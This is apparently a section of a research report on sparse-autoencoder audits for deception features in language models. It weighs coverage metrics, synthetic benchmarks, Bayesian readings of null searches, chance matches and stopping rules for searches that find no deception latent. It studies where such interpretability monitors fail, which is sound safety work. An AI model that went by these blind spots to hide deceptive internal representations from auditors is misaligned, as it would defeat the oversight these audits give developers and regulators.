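An auditor who finds no deception latent would like to know how often her search misses features that the model has. To calculate that rate, she needs the total number of features, which nobody knows for a language model. Counting the latents that match something doesn't give her that total, because the count omits features with no latent. Templeton and colleagues could estimate a miss rate for London boroughs only because a complete list of boroughs already existed.

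Some researchers have therefore studied models of board games, where the rules provide a list of things worth representing. Others have built artificial activations from directions they chose, so they know every feature in the data.

### Chess and Othello as answer keys

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training text contained only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", not board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which would be hard without tracking the pieces.

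Linear probes confirm that both models do this. On the activations after layer 6, they identified the contents of the squares with an F1 of 0.98 for chess and 0.99 for Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports a further check on an Othello model, in which a probe on layer 5 was 99.4% accurate. After the researchers removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance because each square has three possible states. The model therefore seems to have no second linear copy of the board in that layer.

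For chess, Karvonen and colleagues listed 768 features, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For Othello, which has two kinds of disc, they listed 128. They also listed strategic properties of a chess position, such as whether the player to move has a fork (an attack on two pieces at once).

The wording of these features can affect whether a search finds them. Earlier work had found that linear probes succeed when the labels are "mine" and "yours" but fail when they are "white" and "black", because the models track pieces relative to the player whose turn it is. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only activations from just before White's moves, when "mine" always means "white". Someone who had looked for white knights across all moves could have concluded that the model doesn't track them.

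They also left out chess pieces on their starting squares, since one can guess those from how far the game has gone. The first layer contains very little information about the board, but with those pieces included, an SAE on that layer appeared to recover the board with an F1 of 0.52. Without them, it scored 0.01.

### A knight on f3

Coverage, as Karvonen and colleagues define it, is the average over all listed features of how well the best single latent detects each one:

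$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \; \max_{i,\,t} \; F_1(i, t; g)$$

$G$ is the list of features, $i$ is a latent and $t$ is a threshold. A latent counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it ever reaches, and the researchers tried ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. For one latent at one threshold,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct activations}}{\text{all activations} + \text{all occurrences of the feature}}$$

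Take the feature "white knight on f3", and suppose (the numbers are invented) that it is true in 200 of 1,000 positions. Two latents are candidates:

| Latent | Threshold | Positions where on | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 | 0 | 300 | 180 | 0.72 |
| Knight on f3 | 0.2 | 190 | 160 | 0.82 |
| Knight on f3 | 0.5 | 90 | 88 | 0.61 |
| Pawn on e4 and knight on f3 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0.57 |

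The best value is 0.82, so this feature contributes 0.82 to the average. If the dictionary had only the second latent, the feature would contribute 0.57, even though it is present whenever that latent is active.

An auditor instead needs the share of features for which some latent passes her match criterion. If she requires an F1 of 0.8, the knight counts as found. She can't work out this share from the average, because a coverage of 0.5 could mean that half the features have perfect latents and the rest have none, or that every feature has a mediocre latent that fails her criterion.

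### What the dictionaries covered

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, four training methods and a range of sparsity penalties. The best scores for the contents of squares were:

| | SAE, model with random weights | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
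| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

(Elsewhere the paper lists lower SAE scores for chess squares, 0.41 and 0.67, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every latent that, when on, correctly indicated a piece on some square at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a piece on a square whenever any of the latents for that piece and square was on. The latent for a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 qualifies, despite its F1 of 0.57. Several latents like it, each for a different arrangement that includes the knight, could together detect nearly every knight on f3.

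Karvonen and colleagues say the dictionaries contain many latents for such arrangements, which explains how board reconstruction can reach 0.85 when coverage is only 0.48. An auditor looking for one latent per square would report many squares missing, although most of the information is in the dictionary. She could recover that information only because she can label any number of positions automatically, which she can't do for deception.

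A single score can be misleading for the strategic properties. Seven of the twelve that apply to the whole position had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.8. But two of those seven, having a queen and having both bishops, also reached that threshold in a model with random weights, at 0.93 and 0.81. Both properties become less common as a game goes on, so a latent that roughly tracks the move number will detect them fairly well.

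"Can give check on the next move" is a clearer miss. A probe detected it with an F1 of 0.93, so the information was in the model. The best latent scored 0.54, against 0.52 in the model with random weights. A latent that is always on would also score 0.52 if the property held in about 35% of positions. An auditor who knew only the 0.54 might have called the latent a partial match.

### Artificial activations

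Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these features, with varying strengths. The researchers trained SAEs of four designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

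When every feature was equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK dictionary, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8.

The researchers then gave the features unequal frequencies, as in real data, ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

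Differences in how often features occur explain much of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, and the rarest half for about 0.7%. Because rare and common features are equally strong when present, an SAE could miss the rarest 1,600 features and lose less than 1% of the variance.

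Even near-perfect reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered every feature. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports 200 training runs on artificial data in which some features occur only alongside others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary. The median best cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery. The SAEs also used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, which makes good reconstruction easier. The runs cover only ten of 165 planned settings, so other settings might do better.

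Ranking SAE designs by reconstruction can even put them in the wrong order. On *SynthSAEBench*, the Matryoshka SAEs, whose latents matched the true features best, reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but matched the features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the features less well, because they had learned to exploit the overlaps.

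### Scores that leave out the missing features

SynthSAEBench's data resemble a language model's activations much more closely than the 20-feature tree on which Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs. They contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present in each sample. Of these features, 10,880 belong to trees, where a child can be present only with its parent and siblings can't be present together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Features are also randomly correlated. The most common appears in 40% of samples and the rarest in one in 2,000.

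The benchmark's SAEs are deliberately limited to 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries are presumably too narrow as well. The best SAE's F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, each scored against the true feature it matches best, so features with no latent do not affect the score. If those 4,096 latents matched 4,096 different features and the other 12,288 features scored zero, coverage by the chess formula would be about 0.22.

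Chanin used the same data to build the perfect dictionary that he compared with trained SAEs. It contains exactly the first 4,096 true features and gets an F1 of 1.0, even though three quarters of the features are missing. That score makes sense for testing whether latents are clean, but an auditor who read it as coverage would be badly wrong.

Results also depend on how the SAEs were trained. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, Matryoshka came last of four designs, with an average best similarity of 0.31 at an L0 of 20, and TopK came first, with 0.64. The benchmark's makers had found Matryoshka best of five designs, but their five did not include TopK, and they used different training settings and scores. Coverage measured for one team's Matryoshka SAEs therefore may not hold for another's.

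### Whether more width helps

In the board games, SAEs with 8,192 latents had better coverage and board reconstruction than those with 4,096. The usual measures, L0 and how well the model predicts moves from reconstructed activations, did not differ between the two widths, so a researcher relying on them would have seen no reason to train the wider SAE. However, this comparison covers only one doubling of width, and even the best dictionaries scored far below the probes.

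*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) covers a much wider range, from 50 to 10,000 latents, on artificial data with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 features. It measures how well SAEs represent pairs of features that occur together. Scores were poor when there were far fewer latents than features, and generally rose sharply around the point where the two numbers were equal. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses more latents than features, 16,384 for 4,096, and reports that its own training algorithm recovers nearly all the features.

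An auditor of a real model couldn't use such a jump as a stopping rule, widening the dictionary until scores stopped rising, because computing the scores requires knowing the true features. Also, every feature was equally common in both studies. In the first, each was present in a fifth of all samples, so the SAE had no rare features to miss.

Korznikov and colleagues included rare features, and their SAEs missed most of them despite having as many latents as there were features, so too few latents can't have been the reason. Their experiments and those in SynthSAEBench each used only one width, so neither set shows how many of the rare features a wider dictionary would have recovered.

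### Why reconstruction can't certify a search

Suppose an auditor's dictionary explains 85% of the variance in a model's activations. In the artificial data, explaining 71% of the variance could mean recovering 43% of the features or 7% of them. The auditor can't tell what share of the model's features her dictionary has recovered without knowing how many features there are and how common each one is.

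*Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, draws the same conclusion. It checks its dictionaries against 93 labelled concepts because reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether a dictionary captures the structure of the game.

Other common scores have a similar weakness. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each latent's direction close to its random starting value, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Automatically written labels fitted these latents about as well as they fitted the latents of ordinary SAEs (0.88 against 0.90). Another version, with directions fixed at random, scored 0.69 at detecting a known concept with one latent, against 0.72 for a fully trained SAE.

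This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because in that last version the encoder could still learn when each latent should activate. A latent could therefore detect a concept fairly well even though its direction was random. Fully trained SAEs were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection. But the gaps were small, and an auditor who sees sensible labels throughout a dictionary still has little idea whether its directions are ones the model uses.

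### Easier or harder than deception

One could object that these results don't transfer to safety-relevant concepts, because they concern random directions and board positions rather than a language model's representation of something like a motive. Korznikov and colleagues answer that their features occur independently, which should make them easier to separate than real ones, so a more realistic test would be harder. SynthSAEBench describes its benchmark as a lower-bound test. If SAEs fail on data built to satisfy their central assumption, that features are directions, they can hardly do better where that assumption may not hold.

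This reply works only if the artificial data are easier in every respect, and they may not be. Korznikov and colleagues put 3,200 features into 100 dimensions. Random directions overlap more in a small space, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so its features could overlap less. SynthSAEBench sets its level of overlap to resemble a billion features in a model of about that size, but acknowledges that nobody knows the right number. It also warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

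Board squares could be unusually hard for an SAE because so many are occupied at once. A chess position can contain 32 pieces, so a dictionary with one latent per piece and square might need 32 active latents for the board alone. The pressure for sparsity favours latents that combine several pieces, just as it favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". Deception features wouldn't normally be active in such large numbers, so they might be less affected.

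Squares should be easier in most other ways, because they have exact definitions, many come up constantly, and the SAEs were trained only on games. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list reflects what researchers thought to include and that comparable measures for ordinary language remain a significant challenge.

Deception is probably more like a fork than a knight on f3, because it depends on how several things relate to each other. The best latent for forks had an F1 of 0.38. The probe reached only 0.68, and Karvonen and colleagues say more experiments are needed to determine whether the model represents forks at all. A program can label every chess fork correctly, but they still couldn't tell how much of the latent's low score was due to the dictionary.

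## What "no width reveals it" means and how far a null search supports it

Taken literally, "no width reveals a deception feature" is false of every model, because anyone can build a dictionary wide enough to include a latent for any chosen concept. An auditor making the claim has to specify which dictionaries she means and what a latent must do to count as revealing the feature. How much failed searches should then lower her confidence that the feature exists depends mainly on whether different widths tend to miss the same concepts, and there is good reason to think they do.

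### One latent per token

Suppose the auditor has recorded $T$ activation vectors, $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_T$, that all point in different directions. She builds a dictionary of $T$ latents by hand, giving latent $j$ the direction of the $j$th vector, and lets only the most active latent fire:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \frac{\mathbf{x}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_j \rVert}, \qquad f_j(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} & \text{if this is the largest of the } T \text{ products} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

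For the input $\mathbf{x}_j$, latent $j$ is always selected, because its direction aligns with $\mathbf{x}_j$ better than any other. Its activation is $\lVert \mathbf{x}_j \rVert$, so the reconstruction is exactly $\mathbf{x}_j$. The dictionary has learned nothing, yet on these tokens it has no error and an L0 of 1, which no trained SAE can match.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes an infinitely wide dictionary, with latents spread densely over the whole space, as "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, takes this as a warning against treating a longer catalogue of features as a deeper understanding. He compares such a catalogue to the work of a Borges character with a perfect memory, who gives every number its own name and can't see why the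 result isn't a number system.

Whichever set of the $T$ tokens the auditor picks, such as every token on which the model was lying or every token from an odd-numbered page, the dictionary now has latents that cover exactly that set. So some width reveals every such set, including those that don't correspond to any concept.

Requiring the match to hold on new data removes most of this, since there is no particular reason for a latent that stores one token from one lie to respond to the next lie. Some of it remains because she might pool latents. A new lie will activate the latent whose stored vector is closest to it in direction, and if that vector also came from a lie, the pool classifies the new lie correctly. This is nearest-neighbour classification, an old method that often works fairly well. It would work here because the activations separate lies from honest statements, and the dictionary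 would have added nothing. The criterion therefore also has to limit the number of latents, most simply to one.

A quicker way to cheat is to add a probe's direction to the dictionary. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful intent scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, so appending its direction to a dictionary of 16,384 latents would produce a dictionary of 16,385 with an almost perfect harmful-intent latent. Nobody would accept this as a discovery, but to rule it out, the auditor has to restrict her claim to dictionaries that a stated training method produced without labels for the target.

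Trained dictionaries also behave differently from hand-built ones as they get wider. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4, with up to 16 million latents, and fitted a formula to the error. One term in it depends only on $k$, the number of active latents:

$$\exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k)$$

At $k = 32$ this comes to 0.20, so if the fit held at all larger widths, no width would explain more than about 80% of the variance. The remainder may be noise, or it may be structure of a kind that SAEs can't capture, and it could include part of the auditor's target. Extrapolating the formula that far is risky, but the fit suggests that ordinary training would not approach the zero error that a dictionary could reach by memorising every token.

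Existing dictionaries are far from memorisation. The one with 16 million latents was trained on 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. But Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary on GPT-4 grew only as about the 0.65th power of its width. On that trend, a dictionary a thousand times wider would be trained on just over 200 tokens per latent. They point out that the trend must eventually break, since each latent would otherwise have almost no data to learn from.

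A width bound should count only alive latents. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7% of latents were dead, which left about 15 million alive. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary was nominally twice as wide but had only 12 million alive. A bound also doesn't carry over from one model to another, because larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error.

With these repairs, the claim is that no single latent passes this test on texts that weren't used to choose it. The claim covers only dictionaries of up to $W$ alive latents that were trained with this method on these activations.

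What a null result means depends on which test was used. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that a latent may predict sentiment, help to steer it, or mediate the model's own decision about it, and that each of these needs its own test. Finding no latent that detects deceptive text doesn't rule out one that takes part when the model itself deceives, and auditors usually care about the second kind.

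### Three readings

Two people can accept the repaired claim and still disagree about what it says about the model.

A realist thinks that the model either has a deception feature or doesn't, regardless of which dictionaries anyone trains. On this view, dictionaries of different widths are like microscopes of different power, and a null search is a failed observation. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture about "true features" fits this view. Leask and colleagues call the set of units that such a realist hopes to find "canonical", meaning unique, complete and indivisible.

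Smith argues against the strong feature hypothesis, an ambitious version of realism which holds that everything a model computes consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning a person could grasp. He accepts the weaker idea that models represent some properties as directions. He argues that if the strong version were true, wide enough SAEs should converge on a fixed set of features, perhaps with an abrupt change in the scaling curves, and he knew of no sign of this even in toy models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* has since reported such a change, but only in artificial data with equally common features. In a later review of his essay, Smith writes that he should have been more confident, and that the realist view has lost much of its influence among researchers.

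For a realist, a null search lowers the probability that the feature exists. But a model may behave unsafely even if the feature is absent. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a tacit representation, a complex disposition to behave in some way that doesn't break down into explicitly stored rules or facts. A chess-playing network may move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without a feature for the rule. A language model might deceive people in the same way. Every dictionary would then lack a deception latent, and the null result would be correct, even though the model deceives people.

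The realist can also fail to recognise a latent that is there. Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which a program uses internally but which corresponds to nothing in the input or output. He also describes latents in Pythia that, within one circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. The examples that activated them most strongly across the whole dataset suggested something narrower, so someone judging by those examples would have rejected the latents.

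An instrumentalist asks only whether a latent is good for something. Paulo and Belrose recommend this attitude: they would treat an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations, and not as an exhaustive list of the features that the model truly uses. One of the tests that Gao and colleagues ran suits this reading well. They collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language, and fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent. A dictionary's score on a task was the loss of its best latent:

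$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b} \; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \log \sigma(w z_i + b) + (1 - y)\log\big(1 - \sigma(w z_i + b)\big)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer (0 or 1), $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $z_i$ is the latent's value before the SAE discards all but the $k$ largest. A latent can therefore match a concept in this test even if its value is too small to be kept and used in the reconstruction. SAEs with more latents generally scored better. Gao and colleagues warn that the test relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

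For the instrumentalist, "no width reveals it" means that none of these latents serves the auditor's purpose. The auditor can establish this by testing a finite number of latents, without a theory of features. On this reading, the harmful-intent study is no longer puzzling, since it shows only that the probe was a better detector than any single latent. But that is a fact about the tools, and a regulator who reads "no deception latent at any width" in an audit will probably take it as a fact about the model.

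There is also a perspectival reading, on which a concept is present or absent only relative to a level of detail. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler, and he doubts that there is an objective answer. Leask and colleagues come close to this reading when they call the choice of dictionary size "subjective" and say that different sizes offer different granularities. But they are discussing how to choose a tool, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, so calling them perspectivists would go too far.

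On this reading, a dictionary with one base64 latent and a dictionary with three are both right, each at its own level of detail. A null at one width means only that the concept isn't a unit at that level, not that the search missed it. A null at every width means that the concept isn't a unit at any level the auditor tried, which is informative if the levels ran from much coarser than her target to much finer. But she can't add up the nulls as if they were six searches for the same object, because each width tests for a unit at a different level of detail. This reading also isn't enough for an audit, because whether a model lies to a user doesn't depend on which dictionary is used to study it.

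Claims about the searched dictionaries remain valid on all three readings. The claim that the model does not represent the concept requires realism, at least about that concept, and only a realist can treat a null search as evidence about anything beyond the dictionaries.

### What six failures are worth

Let $p$ be the auditor's probability, before she searches, that the model has the feature. Let $D$ be the joint detection probability, meaning the chance that at least one of her dictionaries yields a match if the feature is there. Ignore false matches for now, so that a search for an absent feature always comes back empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the feature is present after a null search is

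$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,(1 - D)}{p\,(1 - D) + 1 - p}$$

Suppose $p = 0.2$ and she searches six widths, each with a 60% chance of revealing the feature if it is present. (The widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary did about that well on London boroughs.) If the six widths miss independently, the chance that all of them miss a feature that is present is $0.4^6$, or 0.4%, and a null search lowers the probability that the feature is present from 20% to about 0.1%. If every width misses the same concepts, $D$ is still 0.6 and the probability falls only to about 9%, the same as after searching one dictionary.

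Reality probably lies between these extremes. One simple way to model this is to suppose that some share $h$ of concepts like her target escape every width, while each width has an independent chance of catching any of the others. Holding the average detection rate at 60% per width gives:

| Share of concepts that no width can catch | Chance that all six miss | Probability of presence after the null |
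|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 7% |
| 40% | 40% | 9% |

More widths barely help once $h$ is above zero, because the probability can't fall below

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h + 1 - p}$$

With $h$ at 10%, going from six widths to a hundred would lower the result from 2.5% to 2.4%. To lower it to 0.1%, the auditor would need evidence that at most about one concept in 250 escapes every width. Six null results can't provide it, because they are the same in every row of the table. If she gives even odds to the top and bottom rows, her answer should be about 5%, roughly midway between 0.1% and 9%.

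The conclusion also depends on the prior. Elhage and colleagues argued that any model that represents the world well should have features for deception in the broad sense, so an auditor might start with a 99% probability that such a feature exists. Six fully correlated misses would lower that to 98%, and six independent ones to 29%. For a narrower target, such as "the model is now concealing information from this user", the prior is lower, but detection is probably less likely too. If the prior is 20% and the search has a 10% chance of detecting the feature, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 18%.

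In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer uses "Probabilistic View" for the idea that a failed search counts as evidence of absence when success was highly expected. He objects that this view doesn't fit the sciences of the distant past, where researchers appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom expected to find any. On his own "Pragmatic View", such appeals are warranted because they provide a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses.

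Detection is often unlikely in interpretability, as it is in those sciences, and Brewer's account describes one good use of a null search. An auditor who finds no deception latent has reason to ask whether the layer was wrong or whether the SAE's training text contained any deception. That is a reason to keep investigating, but it is not enough to certify the model. Someone deciding whether to deploy it still needs to know how probable the feature is, which requires an estimate of $D$.

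### Why widths miss the same concepts

Rarity is probably the main cause. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept that appeared once in twelve million tokens had about a 50% chance of having a latent in the widest dictionary and a lower chance in each of the two narrower ones. If the widest dictionary has no latent for the concept, the other two almost certainly don't either, so $D$ for the three together is barely above 50%.

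Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data suggest that changing the SAE design doesn't help much either. When features differed in frequency, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs about 8% each. If the designs' misses were independent, all four would have missed about 44% of features. If the other three found only features that TopK also found, the figure would be 57%, the same as for TopK alone. The overlap isn't reported, but all four designs found almost exclusively the most common features, so the figure is probably nearer 57%. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of middling frequency but missed some very common ones. For a feature in the rarest half, a null from all four designs would be only slightly stronger evidence of absence than a null from one.

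Other causes of a null result affect every width because the dictionaries share the same training text, model and search procedure. An SAE trained on general text captured refusal poorly because harmful instructions are rare in such text, and training a wider SAE on the same text doesn't make them more common. If harmful intent isn't a single direction in Gemma, no width will produce a single latent for it. At every width, a keyword search would miss a lying latent whose label described speeches about trust, and an unrepresentative set of labelled lies would distort the ranking.

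Misses due to the random seed are closer to independent, so repeated runs reduce them. An average detection rate can still mislead, because most of the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues tracked reappeared either in nearly every run or in very few.

Absorption mostly removes general latents from wide dictionaries, while narrow dictionaries mostly lack specific ones. For a common, general concept, the widths may therefore miss different things, and a sweep could do even better than the independent calculation suggests. A sweep helps least for a concept that is both rare and specific, as a hidden goal would be.

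### Chance matches

The calculation so far assumed that a search never finds a match for an absent feature, but a search over enough latents will find one by chance. The seven widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B contain 2,080,768 latents. If one in 100,000 random latents passes the test, about 21 will pass by chance. The auditor would then almost never see a null result, whether or not the model had the feature. To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, she needs a test that no more than about one in 40 million random latents would pass.

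Stricter tests also reject more real latents. Suppose she has pairs of texts, one deceptive and one honest, and counts a pair as correct if the latent is more active on the deceptive text. An irrelevant latent gets each pair right half the time:

| Requirement | Chance matches among 2.08 million | A latent right on 95% of pairs passes | A latent right on 75% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 17 pairs | 16 | 42% | 0.8% |
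| All of 26 pairs | 0.03 | 26% | 0.06% |
| At least 80 of 100 pairs | 0.001 | Almost always | 15% |

With only a few pairs, a researcher must either accept many chance matches or reject most real latents. A hundred pairs solve this problem for a very good latent, but not for a partial one, such as a deception latent that other latents have absorbed in a quarter of cases.

Matching by direction involves the same trade-off. Latents that had absorbed a first letter in Gemma 2 2B typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the letter's probe. In the model's 2,304-dimensional activation space, about 540 of 65,536 random directions would have a similarity above 0.05 with any given probe. A threshold low enough to catch the absorbing latents would therefore also let in hundreds of accidental matches. A threshold of 0.2 would exclude practically all of the random directions, but also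 the absorbing latents.

These calculations wrongly treat irrelevant latents as random. A latent for crime novels or question marks can pass a test for deception or harmful intent every time if the examples are badly chosen, and adding more examples of the same kind won't reveal the error.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dictionary on Gemma 2 2B with the encoder frozen at random values. Each of its 73,728 latents responded to a random direction, and training could adjust only the latent's threshold and decoder direction. For each concept, they picked the latent that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. Accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 70% for a normally trained dictionary and 50% for guessing. They conclude that size alone can raise a dictionary's score, because some latents in a large dictionary will correlate with any concept by chance. The gap was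 somewhat wider on a causal test of whether editing latents could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The frozen dictionary scored 0.63 and the normally trained one about 0.73.

Text labels also produce another kind of false match. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. The scoring method mostly rewarded explanations for covering the cases where the latent was active, and hardly penalised them for also covering cases where it was inactive. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, so a keyword search of a very wide dictionary may return latents that are much narrower than their labels.

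A latent can get a good label even if the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated the latent. In many settings the labels worked about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, the language model's judgements were little better than guessing.

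A randomised network has no concept of deception, but it still passes on information about which word it received, so many of its latents responded to one word or a few. Latents from the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference. A latent with the well-scoring label "the word *lie*" could therefore come from a network that has learned nothing, so a test that such a latent passes is too lenient, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that recurrence alone doesn't validate a latent's meaning, so finding the same latent at several widths wouldn't establish what it represents.

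False matches can weaken a null result too, because they inflate the estimate of $D$. Suppose the auditor tests her search on concepts she knows the model has, and it finds a match for 60% of them. If an untrained dictionary of the same size would have matched 30% by chance, and chance matches are independent of real ones, the true detection rate is

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.6}{1 - 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

With a prior of 20% and fully correlated misses, the probability that the feature is present after a null search is 12.5%, not the 9% she would have reported.

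## Stopping rules for declaring that no width reveals a feature

An auditor who has found no deception latent can always train another dictionary, so she needs a rule for when to stop. A good rule would also let her estimate how likely her search was to find the feature if it exists. The four rules below are based on published results, but the researchers behind those results did not propose them as stopping rules.

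| Rule | Stop when | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bound | The number of alive latents is well above $1/f$, where $f$ is the concept's frequency per token | A concept this common would probably have its own latent |
| Falling yield | Another width or seed adds few new latents | Another dictionary of the same kind would add little |
| Positive controls | The search finds nearly all of a set of known concepts | The search rarely misses concepts like these |
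| Residual check | A probe can't detect the concept in what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct | The reconstruction error contains no readable trace of the concept |

### Frequency bound

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had about even odds of getting its own latent when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of alive latents. Templeton and colleagues offer this as a rough guide to the width at which a latent should appear. To make it a stopping rule, the auditor has to choose a safety factor $c$ and keep widening until

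$$A \ge \frac{c}{f}$$

where $A$ is the number of alive latents. With $c = 1$ she gets only even odds, so a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens needs about a billion alive latents just for a coin flip.

The right value of $c$ depends on how steeply the odds improve above that point. Templeton and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve but give no formula. Suppose the odds of having a latent grow as $(Af)^k$. A 95% chance means odds of 19 to 1, so $c$ would be 19 if $k = 1$ and about 4.4 if $k = 2$. The once-in-a-billion concept would then need between about 4.4 and 19 billion alive latents.

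Few developers would have enough compute for this. Even a dictionary with a billion alive latents would have about 85 times as many as the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, so training it would take roughly 7,000 times as much compute if compute grows with the square of width. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because in Templeton and colleagues' experiments the best number of training steps grew more slowly than the best number of latents.

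The rule is much more practical for common concepts. One that comes up once in 100,000 tokens needs 1.9 million alive latents even with $c = 19$, and the middle Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had 2.7 million. If the auditor finds no latent for such a concept there, rarity is an unlikely explanation, but she still can't rule out absorption, a bad label or a concept spread over several latents.

The rule fails for a hidden goal because nobody knows $f$. Guessing $f$ is risky because an estimate ten times too high makes the calculated dictionary width ten times too small.

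### Falling yield

A naturalist who keeps recording new species knows that her list is incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate turns this into a number. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), it dates back to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types that have not yet turned up in the sample:

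$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the sample size and $K_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose the naturalist has recorded 20 birds: nine sparrows, six robins, two wrens, an owl, a heron and a kingfisher. Three species have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is 3/20, or 15%. If she had recorded 200 birds and two species had appeared exactly once, the estimate would be 1%.

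An auditor could treat each latent as a bird and each group of matching latents as a species. Latents with no counterpart in any other run are then singletons, or species seen only once, and their share of all latents estimates the share of the next run's latents that would be new. In the nine runs that Paulo and Belrose compared, about 35% of latents had no counterpart, so she would estimate that about 35% of a tenth run's latents would be new. If she kept searching until this figure approached zero, she might never stop.

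Longer training doesn't make every latent reproducible across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with 10 million to 10 billion tokens. As the token count rose, the share of latents that reappeared in at most 5% of other runs fell at first, then leveled off at about 8%.

The estimate is also hard to interpret because it depends on how similar two latents must be to count as the same. Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. When they raised it, the share of unstable latents rose for every SAE design they tried. An auditor could therefore make the yield look high or low by changing the threshold.

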